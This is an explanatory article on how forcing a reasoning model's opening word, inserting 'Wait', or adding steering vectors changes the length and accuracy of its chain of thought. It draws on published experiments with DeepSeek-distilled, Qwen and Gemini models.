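# Forcing a reasoning model to begin with "Okay": effects on the length of its reasoning and on its answers

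## How a model's first word can be chosen for it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Many reasoning models whose weights anyone can download begin that working with one of a few words, mostly "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". The model normally generates this word itself, but an experimenter can write it into the response and let the model continue from there. This can change how long the model reasons and whether it answers correctly.

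In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, Djibo is 17, and five years ago his age and his sister's age added up to 35. The task is to find his sister's age now. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, gave this problem to a small reasoning model twice, once with "First" as its first word and once with "Okay". Starting with "First", the model works out that Djibo was 12 five years ago, subtracts 12 from 35 to get 23, adds the five years back and stops at 28, after 125 tokens (words or pieces of words). Starting with "Okay", it does the same subtraction and also gets 28, but then it checks the result, tries another approach "just to be thorough", verifies once more, and finishes with the same answer after 1,030 tokens.

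"To" works much like "First". *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows two responses from the same model to a harder question, which asks for the greatest whole number x for which |6x² − 47x + 15| is prime. In the response that begins with "To", the model factors the expression into (3x − 1)(2x − 15). A product of two whole numbers can be prime only if one of them is 1 or −1, which leaves four cases, and only x = 8 gives a prime. In the response that begins with "Okay", as the model's responses usually do, it reaches 8 by the same argument but then tries eighteen other whole numbers one at a time. Thirteen of them are smaller than 8, so checking them could not change the answer.

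### Sampling one token at a time

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

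$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Two settings, temperature and top-p, adjust the draw. Temperature widens or narrows the differences between tokens' probabilities. At 0.6, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes a little over three times as likely. A top-p of 0.95 limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the models in most of these experiments, recommends these two values, and Lin's and Liu's teams both use them.

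The formula makes each token depend on all the tokens before it. Inside the network, the mechanism that carries this dependence is attention. At each position t, the network gives every token i so far a score s, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

It then blends the information stored at those positions in proportion to the weights. It does this many times, across many layers, with different scores each time. The rule does not restrict the blend to recent text, so token 800 can draw on token 1 as directly as on token 799. The first word of a response can therefore affect later text both through the sentences it leads into and directly, for as long as later positions give it weight.

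### Two earlier results about how an answer starts

The idea that the first few words of an answer can change the rest is older than reasoning models. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The sentence was a forced opening of more than one word, although people remember it as an instruction.

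Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, dropped the sentence. They took Google's PaLM-2 Large before any training to follow instructions, listed its ten most likely first tokens for a question, and continued from each by always taking the most likely next token. In one question, a man buys 16 glasses that cost $5 each, except that every second glass costs 60% of that price. The most likely first token led directly to the wrong answer, $60. The tenth led to a sentence beginning "We can calculate", followed by the working and the right answer, $64.

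Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence to choose among the ten continuations without knowing the correct answer. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely token, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. For the question about glasses, the gap was 0.029 on the direct path and 0.994 on the path with working. Choosing by confidence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, while randomly sampling ten responses and taking a majority vote reached only 40.6%. Wang and Zhou attribute the shortfall to the first token, which varied too little between samples, so the model seldom started on a path that led to working, even though it could produce it.

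Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) later applied the same procedure to reasoning models in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* In doing so, they noticed how much depended on the first words "Okay" and "To".

### The thinking block, and how to write into it

A chat model receives its conversation as a single string. A chat template formats this string, using special tokens to mark where the user's and the model's turns begin. A reasoning model begins its response with a thinking block, which sits between an opening and a closing tag. The block contains the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. The answer follows the closing tag.

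The model learns the tags as a convention during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a template, used to train DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, that asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. DeepSeek rewarded responses that followed this format. The text between the tags has no special status. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes that reasoning traces "really are just text".

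Since it is all one string, anyone who controls the string can write the beginning of the response as well as the question. This is prefilling, and it is routine. Ronacher gives the example of DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models: to switch reasoning on it prefills the opening tag, and to switch reasoning off it prefills the closing tag. (Not every model works like this. OpenAI's GPT-OSS labels its reasoning as a separate channel, and the model itself generates the label.) Forcing an opening takes the same trick one word further. The string that Lin and colleagues send consists of these pieces, in this order:

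1. a special token that opens the user's turn
2. the question
3. a special token that opens the model's turn
4. the opening tag of the thinking block
5. a line break
6. the word "To"

The first five are the template that DeepSeek recommends, and only the sixth is new. The model generates everything after "To", starting with "determine" in the response about primes.

Ronacher notes that companies with closed models usually hide the reasoning. Experimenters can see and edit both the reasoning and the string in open-weight models, so these models are the natural choice for this kind of work.

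### Long chains of thought, and models that copy them

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reserve the term "long chain of thought" for reasoning that is unusually long and that also explores several paths, goes back when one fails, and corrects its own mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues similarly distinguish linear reasoning, which goes from step to step and never returns to check, from backtracking reasoning, which revisits its steps. Phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "alternatively" are signs of backtracking. Djibo's sister gets linear reasoning when the model begins with "First" and backtracking reasoning when it begins with "Okay".

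A model can learn to backtrack without being shown how. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. During training, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek's next model, DeepSeek-R1, had a longer training process. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), one stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and more reinforcement learning followed.

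Smaller models can acquire long chains of thought with less compute through distillation, in which a weaker model learns to predict a stronger model's written solutions token by token. Yeo and colleagues drew between 32 and 256 solutions from a teacher model for each of 7,500 mathematics problems, discarded those with wrong answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on the rest. When the teacher wrote long chains of thought, the Llama model passed 70% on a standard mathematics test and was still improving, but it levelled off below 55% when the teacher wrote short ones.

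DeepSeek released several distilled models alongside R1, built on Llama and on Alibaba's Qwen models. Researchers first studied the opening word closely in these R1-distilled models, and one of them answered both questions above. The models learned from both linear and backtracking DeepSeek text, which helps explain why the opening word has an effect.

Besides GSM8K, three sets of questions are common in tests of these models. MATH-500 has 500 problems at the level of school mathematics competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest in which every answer is a number. Researchers add the year to its name, as in AIME24. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

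### Free and forced openings

It is natural to worry that a forced "Okay" is somehow not the real thing. Perhaps a model that would have begun with "To" behaves oddly when someone puts another word in its place. For a single question the formula settles this. Split off the first factor:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2, y_3, \dots \mid x, y_1)$$

With a free opening, the model samples y₁ from the first factor and everything else from the second. A forced opening skips the first draw. After "Okay", the second factor is the same in both cases, because the model computes it from the text so far, which doesn't show whether the model chose the word itself. So continuations have exactly the same distribution after a forced "Okay" as after a free one, with the same spread of lengths and the same chance of a right answer.

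A forced "Okay" is equivalent to one the model generates itself only if the rest of the string, including the line break, and the sampling settings are the same. If the model would never open with "Okay" on a given question, there is no unforced equivalent, and the continuation shows only how the model proceeds from an opening it would not have generated.

Averages over many questions are another matter. Free openings do not fall evenly across questions, and a forced opening does. Here is an invented case with two questions, an easy one and a hard one:

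| | Easy question | Hard question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the model opens with "Okay" | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that it opens with "To" | 90% | 10% |
| Mean length after "Okay" | 400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Mean length after "To" | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |

If each question is run 100 times with free openings, ten of the responses that begin with "Okay" come from the easy question and ninety from the hard one. Their mean length is (10 × 400 + 90 × 2,000) / 100 = 1,840 tokens. The responses that begin with "To" come mostly from the easy question and average 140 tokens, so "Okay" responses appear about thirteen times as long. If each word is instead forced equally often on both questions, the means become 1,200 and 300 tokens. Their ratio is four, which is the true ratio for each question. The rest of the apparent difference arose because the hard question led to more "Okay" openings.

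Free responses can even show an effect where none exists. Suppose the first word had no effect on length, and responses averaged 400 tokens on the easy question and 2,000 on the hard one with either opening. The free averages would still be 1,840 for "Okay" and 560 for "To", while the forced averages would both be 1,200. Comparisons of accuracy can mislead in the same way. If a model tends to begin its responses to hard questions with "Okay", its free responses will make the word look worse for accuracy than it is.

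A table that groups responses by the first word the model chose itself cannot show on its own that the word changes anything. Liu and colleagues report averages for both free and forced openings on GSM8K. For free openings they pool all the responses that begin with a given word, while for forced openings they average within each question first and then across questions. In both cases, responses that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are longer on average than those that begin with "To" or "First", so the gap is not only due to the model choosing different words for different questions.

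## Replacing "Okay" with "To" in DeepSeek's distilled models

Lin and colleagues first ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH-500 and looked at the first word of each of its 100 shortest and 100 longest responses. The shortest averaged 262.5 tokens and tended to begin with "To" or "First", while the longest averaged 24,389.2 tokens and tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright".

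Both groups come from the extremes of the length distribution. The model's average response on MATH-500 has about 3,400 tokens, so the 100 longest responses together contain more text than 500 average ones. Lin's team must therefore have sampled each of the 500 questions several times, and a few hard problems could have supplied most of the long responses. The openings were also unforced, so the count could only suggest a hypothesis, which Lin and colleagues tested by forcing the model to begin with "To".

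### Forcing "To" on four benchmarks

The 7B and 32B models each answered every question eight times with the normal template and eight times with "To" added, up to a limit of 32,768 tokens. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME24, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Averaged across the benchmarks, adding "To" cut the number of tokens by a factor of 5.4 in the 7B model and 3.3 in the 32B model. The 7B model kept 60% of its accuracy and the 32B model kept 68%.

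| | 7B: accuracy | 7B: mean tokens | 32B: accuracy | 32B: mean tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, normal template | 92.9% | 3,404 | 94.2% | 2,947 |
| AIME24, normal template | 52.5% | 12,451 | 69.2% | 10,680 |
| GPQA Diamond, normal template | 46.6% | 6,189 | 61.1% | 5,493 |
| LiveCodeBench, normal template | 48.1% | 8,467 | 72.4% | 6,897 |
| Average, normal template | 60.0% | 7,628 | 74.2% | 6,504 |
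| Average with "To" (estimate) | 36% | 1,400 | 50% | 2,000 |

The last row applies the four published ratios to the averages above it, so it is only approximate.

In a caption, Lin and colleagues describe the performance with "To" as "comparable" to that of regular responses, "given the substantial token reduction". That is generous even with the qualification, since the 7B model loses about two in five of its correct answers. Guessing also accounts for some of the 60% it keeps. GPQA Diamond offers four choices per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, more than half of the 7B model's usual 46.6%.

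The effect on length is much harder to doubt. Both templates were used on the same questions equally often, so difficulty can't explain the gap. If anything, 5.4 is an underestimate of the difference between the two words, because the model sometimes begins with "To" under the normal template as well. Lin and colleagues suggest that the short style would suit "simple or routine requests", but none of these four benchmarks consists of such requests.

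### Turning the contrast into a steering vector

A forced word offers only a choice between one opening and another. Lin and colleagues wanted a control that they could turn up and down, and they looked for it in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They built it separately for each model:

1. They drew a linear and a backtracking response from the model for each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, and kept the pairs in which both answers were correct. About 6,000 pairs remained.
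2. They cut the linear response after its first two steps, counting a blank line as the end of a step. They cut the backtracking response at whichever step brought it closest to the same length.
3. They ran both pieces of text through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token, in every layer.
4. For 2,000 pairs they subtracted the backtracking state from the linear one. For another 2,000 they subtracted the other way round.
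5. They applied principal component analysis to all 4,000 differences. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and that direction became the steering vector.

A vector built from complete responses could make the model stop early, because the end of a response carries signals that the reasoning is over. A linear response also reaches its conclusion at a length where a backtracking one is still under way. Using short pieces of equal length avoids these problems and cancels out information about the model's position in the text.

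The change of sign in step 4 matters because principal component analysis measures variation around the average. Suppose that every linear-minus-backtracking difference consists of a shared part m and some noise eᵢ. If all the differences pointed the same way, subtracting the average would remove m, the very thing the method should find. With half of them reversed, the average is close to zero and the variance along a direction u (of length one) is roughly

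$$(u \cdot m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(u \cdot e_i)$$

This is largest when u lines up with m, provided that the shared part is large compared with the noise. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so Lin and colleagues chose the one that makes the vector point from backtracking towards linear reasoning. They then tested the vector on the remaining 2,000 pairs, and in the last layers it told the two directions of difference apart almost perfectly.

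To steer the model, they added a multiple of the vector v to the hidden state h in these later layers (19 to 27 of 28 in the 7B model), at every token the model generated:

$$h^{l} \leftarrow h^{l} + \alpha \, v^{l}$$

Here l is the layer and α is the strength. A positive α pushes towards linear reasoning and a negative α towards backtracking.

Lin and colleagues also built a version of the vector using only the hidden state at the first token, the opening word. On GPQA Diamond, it changed the length of the 7B model's responses in the right direction, but only about half as much as the standard vector did. At α = 8, the average response fell from 6,189 tokens to 4,872, compared with 3,712 for the standard vector. Some of the difference between the two styles is therefore already present at the opening word, though it is stronger in the text that follows.

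### How accuracy changes with the strength

Lin and colleagues tried seven strengths on the two distilled models and on two reasoning models from Alibaba, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B. For five of the strengths, the table gives the average change in accuracy over the four benchmarks, in percentage points, followed by the change in the number of tokens.

| α | R1-distilled 7B | R1-distilled 32B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B |
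| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −6 | +1.32 / +28% | +1.40 / +46% | +0.89 / +15% | +1.09 / +14% |
| −4 | +1.69 / +21% | +1.98 / +32% | +1.05 / +10% | +1.15 / +8% |
| 4 | −1.12 / −15% | −3.27 / −26% | −0.17 / −11% | −1.35 / −6% |
| 8 | −2.27 / −33% | −6.65 / −47% | −1.25 / −16% | −2.12 / −12% |
| 16 | −11.2 / −60% | −24.9 / −82% | −3.40 / −24% | −3.12 / −19% |

The gains from slower reasoning are small, and individual results are uncertain. On AIME24, the 7B model's rise from 52.5% to 55.4% at α = −4 amounts to seven more correct responses out of 240. The overall pattern is more convincing. At α = −4, accuracy rose in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark and stayed level in the other, even though Lin and colleagues built the vectors from mathematics problems alone. At α = −6, all four models used more tokens than at −4 but had lower average accuracy.

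Steering towards linear reasoning lowered accuracy most on hard questions. At α = 16, the distilled 32B model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 74.3% on MATH-500 and from 69.2% to 21.7% on the harder AIME24. QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 97.4% to 96.6%. The same α steers some models more strongly than others, partly because Lin and colleagues steered 20 layers in the distilled 32B model and only 9 to 15 in the others.

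The vector also seems to give more accuracy per token than forcing "To". At α = 12, the distilled 32B model averaged 58.7% accuracy with about 2,250 tokens, while the estimate for "To" is 50% with about 2,000.

Steering had an even larger advantage over cutting the reasoning off. For this comparison, Lin and colleagues let the model reason normally until it had used as many tokens as the steered model averaged on the same question, then inserted the words "Final Answer". Steering was 8.2 points more accurate at α = 4 and 11.4 points more accurate at α = 16. This may be because steered reasoning usually reaches a conclusion within its shorter length, while the cut can fall in the middle of an argument.

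### Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had earlier controlled the length of a model's reasoning by intervening at its end instead of its beginning. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples from Google's Gemini to produce s1-32B. Their method, budget forcing, shortens the reasoning by inserting the closing tag of the thinking block when the model reaches a limit. To lengthen the reasoning, they block that tag when the model is about to generate it and insert "Wait" instead.

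In one example, s1-32B counts the r's in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy on AIME24 from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems and the model answered each once, so the gain is two problems. The evidence that "Wait" works better than other words is even weaker. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the closing tag twice, the model solved 16 problems with "Wait" and 15 with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. Adding a word did seem better than only blocking the tag, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.8 points. The gains levelled off at about six continuations, and blocking the tag too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

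Lin and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding "Wait" in their four models. Adding it once changed average accuracy by −0.33 points in the distilled 7B model, −0.02 in the distilled 32B model, +0.13 in QwQ-32B and −1.90 in Qwen3-8B. Adding it three times lowered the average in all four. In the distilled 32B model, three additions more than doubled the length, from 6,504 to 14,557 tokens, and lowered accuracy by 0.65 points. Steering at α = −4 raised that model's accuracy by almost two points, with a length of about 8,600 tokens.

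Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, got better results with "Wait". They tested three R1-distilled models with up to three forced continuations and 9,216 tokens of reasoning. "Wait" raised the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 89.4% to 92.2%, and that of an 8B Llama model from 79.6% to 86.0%. On AIME24, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.1% to 47.2%, a change too small to distinguish from chance given standard errors of 0.8.

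The two teams' results for the 7B model on MATH-500 disagree less than they seem to. The model scored 92.2% with "Wait" in Ringel's tests and 92.9% without it in Lin's. The teams used different prompts and token limits, so "Wait" may have recovered accuracy that the model had lost under Ringel's set-up.

The grading method can even reverse the result. Ringel and colleagues asked the model to put each final answer in a box, and first graded the responses with a program that searched for the box. By that measure, "Wait" lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on a corrected version of GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%. They then had a language model judge the answers that the program could not read, and "Wait" now raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. With "Wait", the model had put 77% of its answers in a box, compared with 83% without it.

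Ringel and colleagues also created a new token to add in place of a word, and used reinforcement learning to adjust only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. On GSM8K, the Llama model scored 78.4% with no added token, 84.9% with "Wait" and 93.8% with the new token. On AIME, neither "Wait" nor the new token had much effect on the two Qwen models' scores.

"Wait" is not a good choice for every model either. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, by inserting a word as soon as the token that ends a response became one of the two most likely next tokens. On MultiArith, a set of elementary arithmetic questions, accuracy was 15.6% with no insertion, 21.1% with "Wait" and 50.6% with "Well". Much of the room for improvement probably came from empty responses, which made up 58% of the same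 model's wrong responses on GSM8K. Getting such a model to answer at all is different from making a reasoning model recheck its work.

Muennighoff and colleagues wondered whether budget forcing would work better with models trained by reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports one discouraging case, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B trained with a fixed budget of about 4,000 tokens. Removing the closing tag and adding "Wait" made the model write more, but did not restore the usual gains from longer reasoning.

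Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled from s1-32B until every response was shorter than a chosen limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that the model writes more when it has made a mistake and has to backtrack. If so, length is partly a sign of difficulty, as it may be in Lin's count of opening words. Steering at α = −4 lengthened responses to the same questions and accuracy rose slightly, so longer reasoning can help even if the longest responses a model writes on its own are often wrong.

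### Changing the style without changing the word

In the experiment with "To", the word and the style of reasoning always changed together, but steering can separate them. Lin and colleagues show responses at several steering strengths to an AIME24 problem about Aya, who walks nine kilometres every morning and then stops at a coffee shop. The problem gives her total time at two walking speeds and asks for the total at a third. The correct answer is 204 minutes.

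Without steering, the 7B model begins with "Alright", interrupts itself with "Wait", checks its result against the second speed and recaps the whole solution. At α = 8 it begins with "Okay, so I have this problem", but sets up two equations, solves them and stops without checking. The response at α = 16 also begins with "Okay" and is just as direct. At α = −4 the model begins with "Okay" too, but verifies both given cases before it finishes. All four responses reach 204. These are single samples, but they show that linear reasoning can follow "Okay", even though the word makes backtracking likely.

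Average length and accuracy change gradually with α, and a negative α makes the model check its work more than it normally does. These results seem to fit poorly with Lin and colleagues' description of a switch between two modes, although the choice between "To" and "Okay" looks like one. The averages could still come from a mixture of two kinds of response, with α changing only the proportions. The responses about Aya at α = 8 and 16 are evidence against this, because they keep some of the conversational style of backtracking reasoning but drop the checks.

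Experimenters can also use words as a graded control by varying how many they insert. In *AlphaOne*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues insert words at random points to encourage slow reasoning. The probability of an insertion follows a schedule, and after a chosen moment they force the reasoning to end. A single opening word has no such schedule because it comes once and applies to the whole response.

Lin and colleagues then varied α within a response, according to how difficult each token seemed. Any layer's hidden state can yield a prediction of the next token, so they compared the predictions of early layers with that of the final layer and took a large disagreement as a sign of difficulty. "Wait", "Alternatively" and "multiply" were among the tokens with the largest disagreements. When a token's disagreement was well above those of the previous eight tokens, they set α to −4. Otherwise they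 raised it by 2 at each token until it reached 4.

Across the four models, on three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.26 points and used 8.56% fewer tokens than normal reasoning. To test whether the timing mattered, Lin and colleagues also chose between −4 and 4 by coin flip at every token. On AIME24, the 7B model then scored 52.5%, the same as normal, and used 14,505 tokens. With the difficulty signal, it scored 53.8% and used 10,851. The difference in accuracy is only three responses out of 240, but the model used a quarter fewer tokens with the difficulty signal, and the reduction was about as large on GPQA Diamond.

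## Capital cities and base-7 sums: when a forced "Okay" helps and when it hurts

Lin and colleagues forced the opening "To" on hard questions, where reasoning less can easily lower a model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also tried much easier questions, where the better opening depended on the task. "Okay" raised accuracy on sums in base 7, while "To" did better on questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

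Nguyen and colleagues used three R1-distilled models: two built on Qwen, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one built on Llama, with 8 billion. Wang and Zhou's procedure of continuing from several likely first tokens had produced both linear and backtracking responses from the same model. Nguyen and colleagues then forced a range of openings, including "Okay", "Alright", "Let" and "To", using DeepSeek's recommended settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

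### Four mathematics tests

Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, considerably longer responses and higher accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME24 and AIME25. Accuracy varied by up to 20% depending on the opening, and response length varied by a factor of up to 5.8.

The length factor of 5.8 is close to the 5.4 that Lin and colleagues measured when they forced "To" on the 7B model. But 5.4 is an average over four benchmarks, while 5.8 is the largest gap among three models, four tests and several openings, so the typical gap must be smaller. The largest gap in accuracy is harder to interpret, because chance alone can give a single run on the 30 problems of one AIME a standard error of up to nine percentage points. The largest of many such differences is usually due in part to chance.

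### Adding 66 and 50 in base 7

Base 7 has only the digits 0 to 6, and each place is worth seven times the place to its right. Six plus three is nine, which is one seven and two ones, so the answer in base 7 is 12. A model that answers "9" has added in base 10 and given a digit that base 7 doesn't have.

Researchers call such tasks counterfactual because they change a rule that normally holds, so the memorised answer is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tell the model that it is a mathematician and that all numbers are in base 7, then ask it to work out the sum step by step and put the result in a box. They took their wording from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), who tested language models on such tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*

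When the models chose their own opening, they mostly reasoned linearly on these sums. Forcing a backtracking opening such as "Okay" could improve performance "by up to 60%", according to Nguyen and colleagues. That sentence doesn't specify the unit, model or number of questions, so the figure supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. A gain of 60 percentage points would mean the default accuracy was at most 40%, while a relative gain of 60% could mean a rise from 50% to 80%, or from 10% to 16%.

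Two responses from the Llama model show what can go wrong. The question is 66 + 50 in base 7, and the correct answer is 146.

In its default response, the model begins with "First" and adds the columns from the right. Six plus zero is 6. Six plus five is eleven, which is one seven with 4 left over, so it writes down the 4 and carries the 1. It now has all three digits of the correct answer, but gives the sum as 116. After the thinking block, it goes through the columns again, gets the same 4 and carry, adds the carry to itself for no reason, and puts 116 in the box.

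The model did the base-7 arithmetic correctly but then answered 116, which is 66 + 50 in base ten. A memorised answer seems to have replaced the calculated one, though the model could also have made a copying slip that happened to produce that number.

With "Okay" forced, the same model first converts to base ten, where 66 becomes 48 and 50 becomes 35. These add up to 83, which converts back to 146 in base 7. The model then adds the columns directly, gets 146 again, rechecks each step and converts the result to 83 once more. That last check would have exposed the default response's mistake, because 116 in base 7 is 49 + 7 + 6 = 62, not 83.

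### The capital of Greece

On the questions about capitals, the models reasoned at length by default, which lowered their accuracy. They did better with short, linear reasoning after openings such as "To".

Nguyen and colleagues show two responses from the 1.5B model to "What is the capital of Greece?" When the forced opening is "The", the thinking block starts with "The capital of Greece is Athens". Its only other sentence wrongly calls Athens the capital of "the island of Greece", but this error comes after the answer and does no harm.

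When forced to begin with "Okay", the model writes just over 500 words of reasoning. In the second paragraph it writes "I also remember that Athens is the capital of Greece", then begins the next sentence with "Wait" and brings up Thessaloniki. It then places Thessaloniki in the south of the country (it is in the north), puts it on an island that does not exist, mentions having heard "conflicting information" about which city is the capital, and settles on Thessaloniki.

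So in this response, the model reasoned its way from a right answer to a wrong one. The length limit didn't cause the error, since the response used a small fraction of the 32,768 tokens and closed its thinking block normally. Answer extraction, which had distorted Ringel's first results for "Wait", didn't cause it either, because the response's last sentence names the wrong city.

One response can't show how many of the losses on capitals happened this way. It would help to count the responses that name the right capital in the reasoning but give a different one at the end. This would separate abandoned answers from cases where the model never named the right capital, and from any where it looped until it reached the limit.

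Doubt can also lead the model to the right answer. *Reasoning modes*, a blog post about the same research, quotes a response beginning with "Okay" about the capital of Vietnam. The model first writes that the capital probably isn't one of the really big cities "like Ho Chi Minh or Hanoi", then "Wait, no, actually, I think Hanoi is the capital." Backtracking corrected the mistake here, although the model might never have made it in a shorter response.

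The model can check a base-7 sum by doing it in two ways. If column addition and conversion to base ten agree, both are probably right. To check a capital city, it can only compare one memory with others that may be less reliable. In the response about Greece, it writes that it should find a reliable source, but it has none to consult.

### Overthinking and underthinking

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models overthink the capital-city questions and underthink the base-7 sums. They argue that reasoning style depends on irrelevant features of wording instead of what the problem needs, and attribute this to the mixture of styles in the training data.

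As a description of the results, this holds up well. For a single question, the default accuracy is an average of the accuracies after each possible opening, weighted by how often the model chooses it. Suppose the model opens with "Okay" with probability q and otherwise with a word that leads to linear reasoning. Forcing "Okay" then changes accuracy by

$$a_{\text{Okay}} - a_{\text{default}} = (1 - q)\,(a_{\text{Okay}} - a_{\text{linear}})$$

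Forcing "Okay" produces a large gain only if "Okay" is much better than the alternative and the model seldom chooses it. If the model already began with "Okay" nine times in ten, forcing it could add at most ten points. The same formula, with the two styles swapped, applies to forcing "To" on the capitals questions.

It is less clear why the defaults differ. The base-7 prompt is long and formal, gives the model a role and requests a boxed result, while the question about Greece is a single plain sentence. The formal wording may encourage a textbook solution whatever the problem. The model would still be responding to wording, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, but its default on base-7 sums would depend partly on the template. Putting the capital questions into the formal template and the sums into a single plain sentence would test this.

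The printed responses also come from different models, an 8B Llama for the sum and a 1.5B Qwen for the capital. The smaller model's geography is poor even in its short response. An 8B model might go back and forth just as long about Greece and still answer Athens, in which case the extra reasoning would waste tokens without reducing accuracy.

"Underthinking" may also be a misleading label for the response that ended in 116. The model worked out the hard part, the carry, correctly twice, but it didn't compare its answer with its working. An instruction to compare them might fix the error with far fewer tokens than a full backtracking response.

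*Reasoning modes* raises the possibility that training teaches a model "the syntax of reasoning behaviors without the substance". The response about Greece fits that description, because the model writes "But I should verify this" and then invents another detail about the city's location. The response about 66 + 50 does not fit, since each check is a real calculation that could have given a different number.

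### Whether reasoning helps with facts in other models

Experiments on larger models suggest that written reasoning can help with recalling facts, although the capitals result might suggest the opposite. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, three hybrid reasoning models whose thinking block can be switched on or off. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult questions with short factual answers, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates.

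All three models did better on both sets with reasoning turned on. Gekhman and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. In some cases pass@k nearly doubled, such as for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Guessing more widely can also raise pass@k, but it would not raise accuracy on a single answer, which improved too.

The gain also did not come from breaking complicated questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one step, and the benefit was no larger on the rest, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

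For comparison with calculation, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the hybrid model Qwen3-8B with its thinking block on and off. The last column of the table gives the net reduction in wrong answers as a share of those made with reasoning off.

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 82.9% | 92.8% | 58% |
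| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B | 24.0% | 63.3% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 59.1% | 22% |
| EntityQuestions | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.7% | 56.9% | 21% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20.6% | 27.9% | 9% |

Reasoning removed more than half the errors in mathematics and between a tenth and a fifth of the errors on factual questions. These results come from different models, so the comparison is rough. It probably understates the benefit for mathematics, because Qwen3-8B still wrote out reasoning in its visible answers when its thinking block was off. Wang and colleagues used another model to judge those answers, and it classified more than nine in ten as containing reasoning.

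A model's errors on factual questions include facts it never learned, which no amount of reasoning can bring back. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these from facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in three steps:

1. They gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored.
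2. They asked four questions about the fact without that text, two in each direction. For example, one can ask where Oasis played their first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had to be right more than half the time on every question to count as knowing the fact.
3. They ran the four questions both with and without reasoning.

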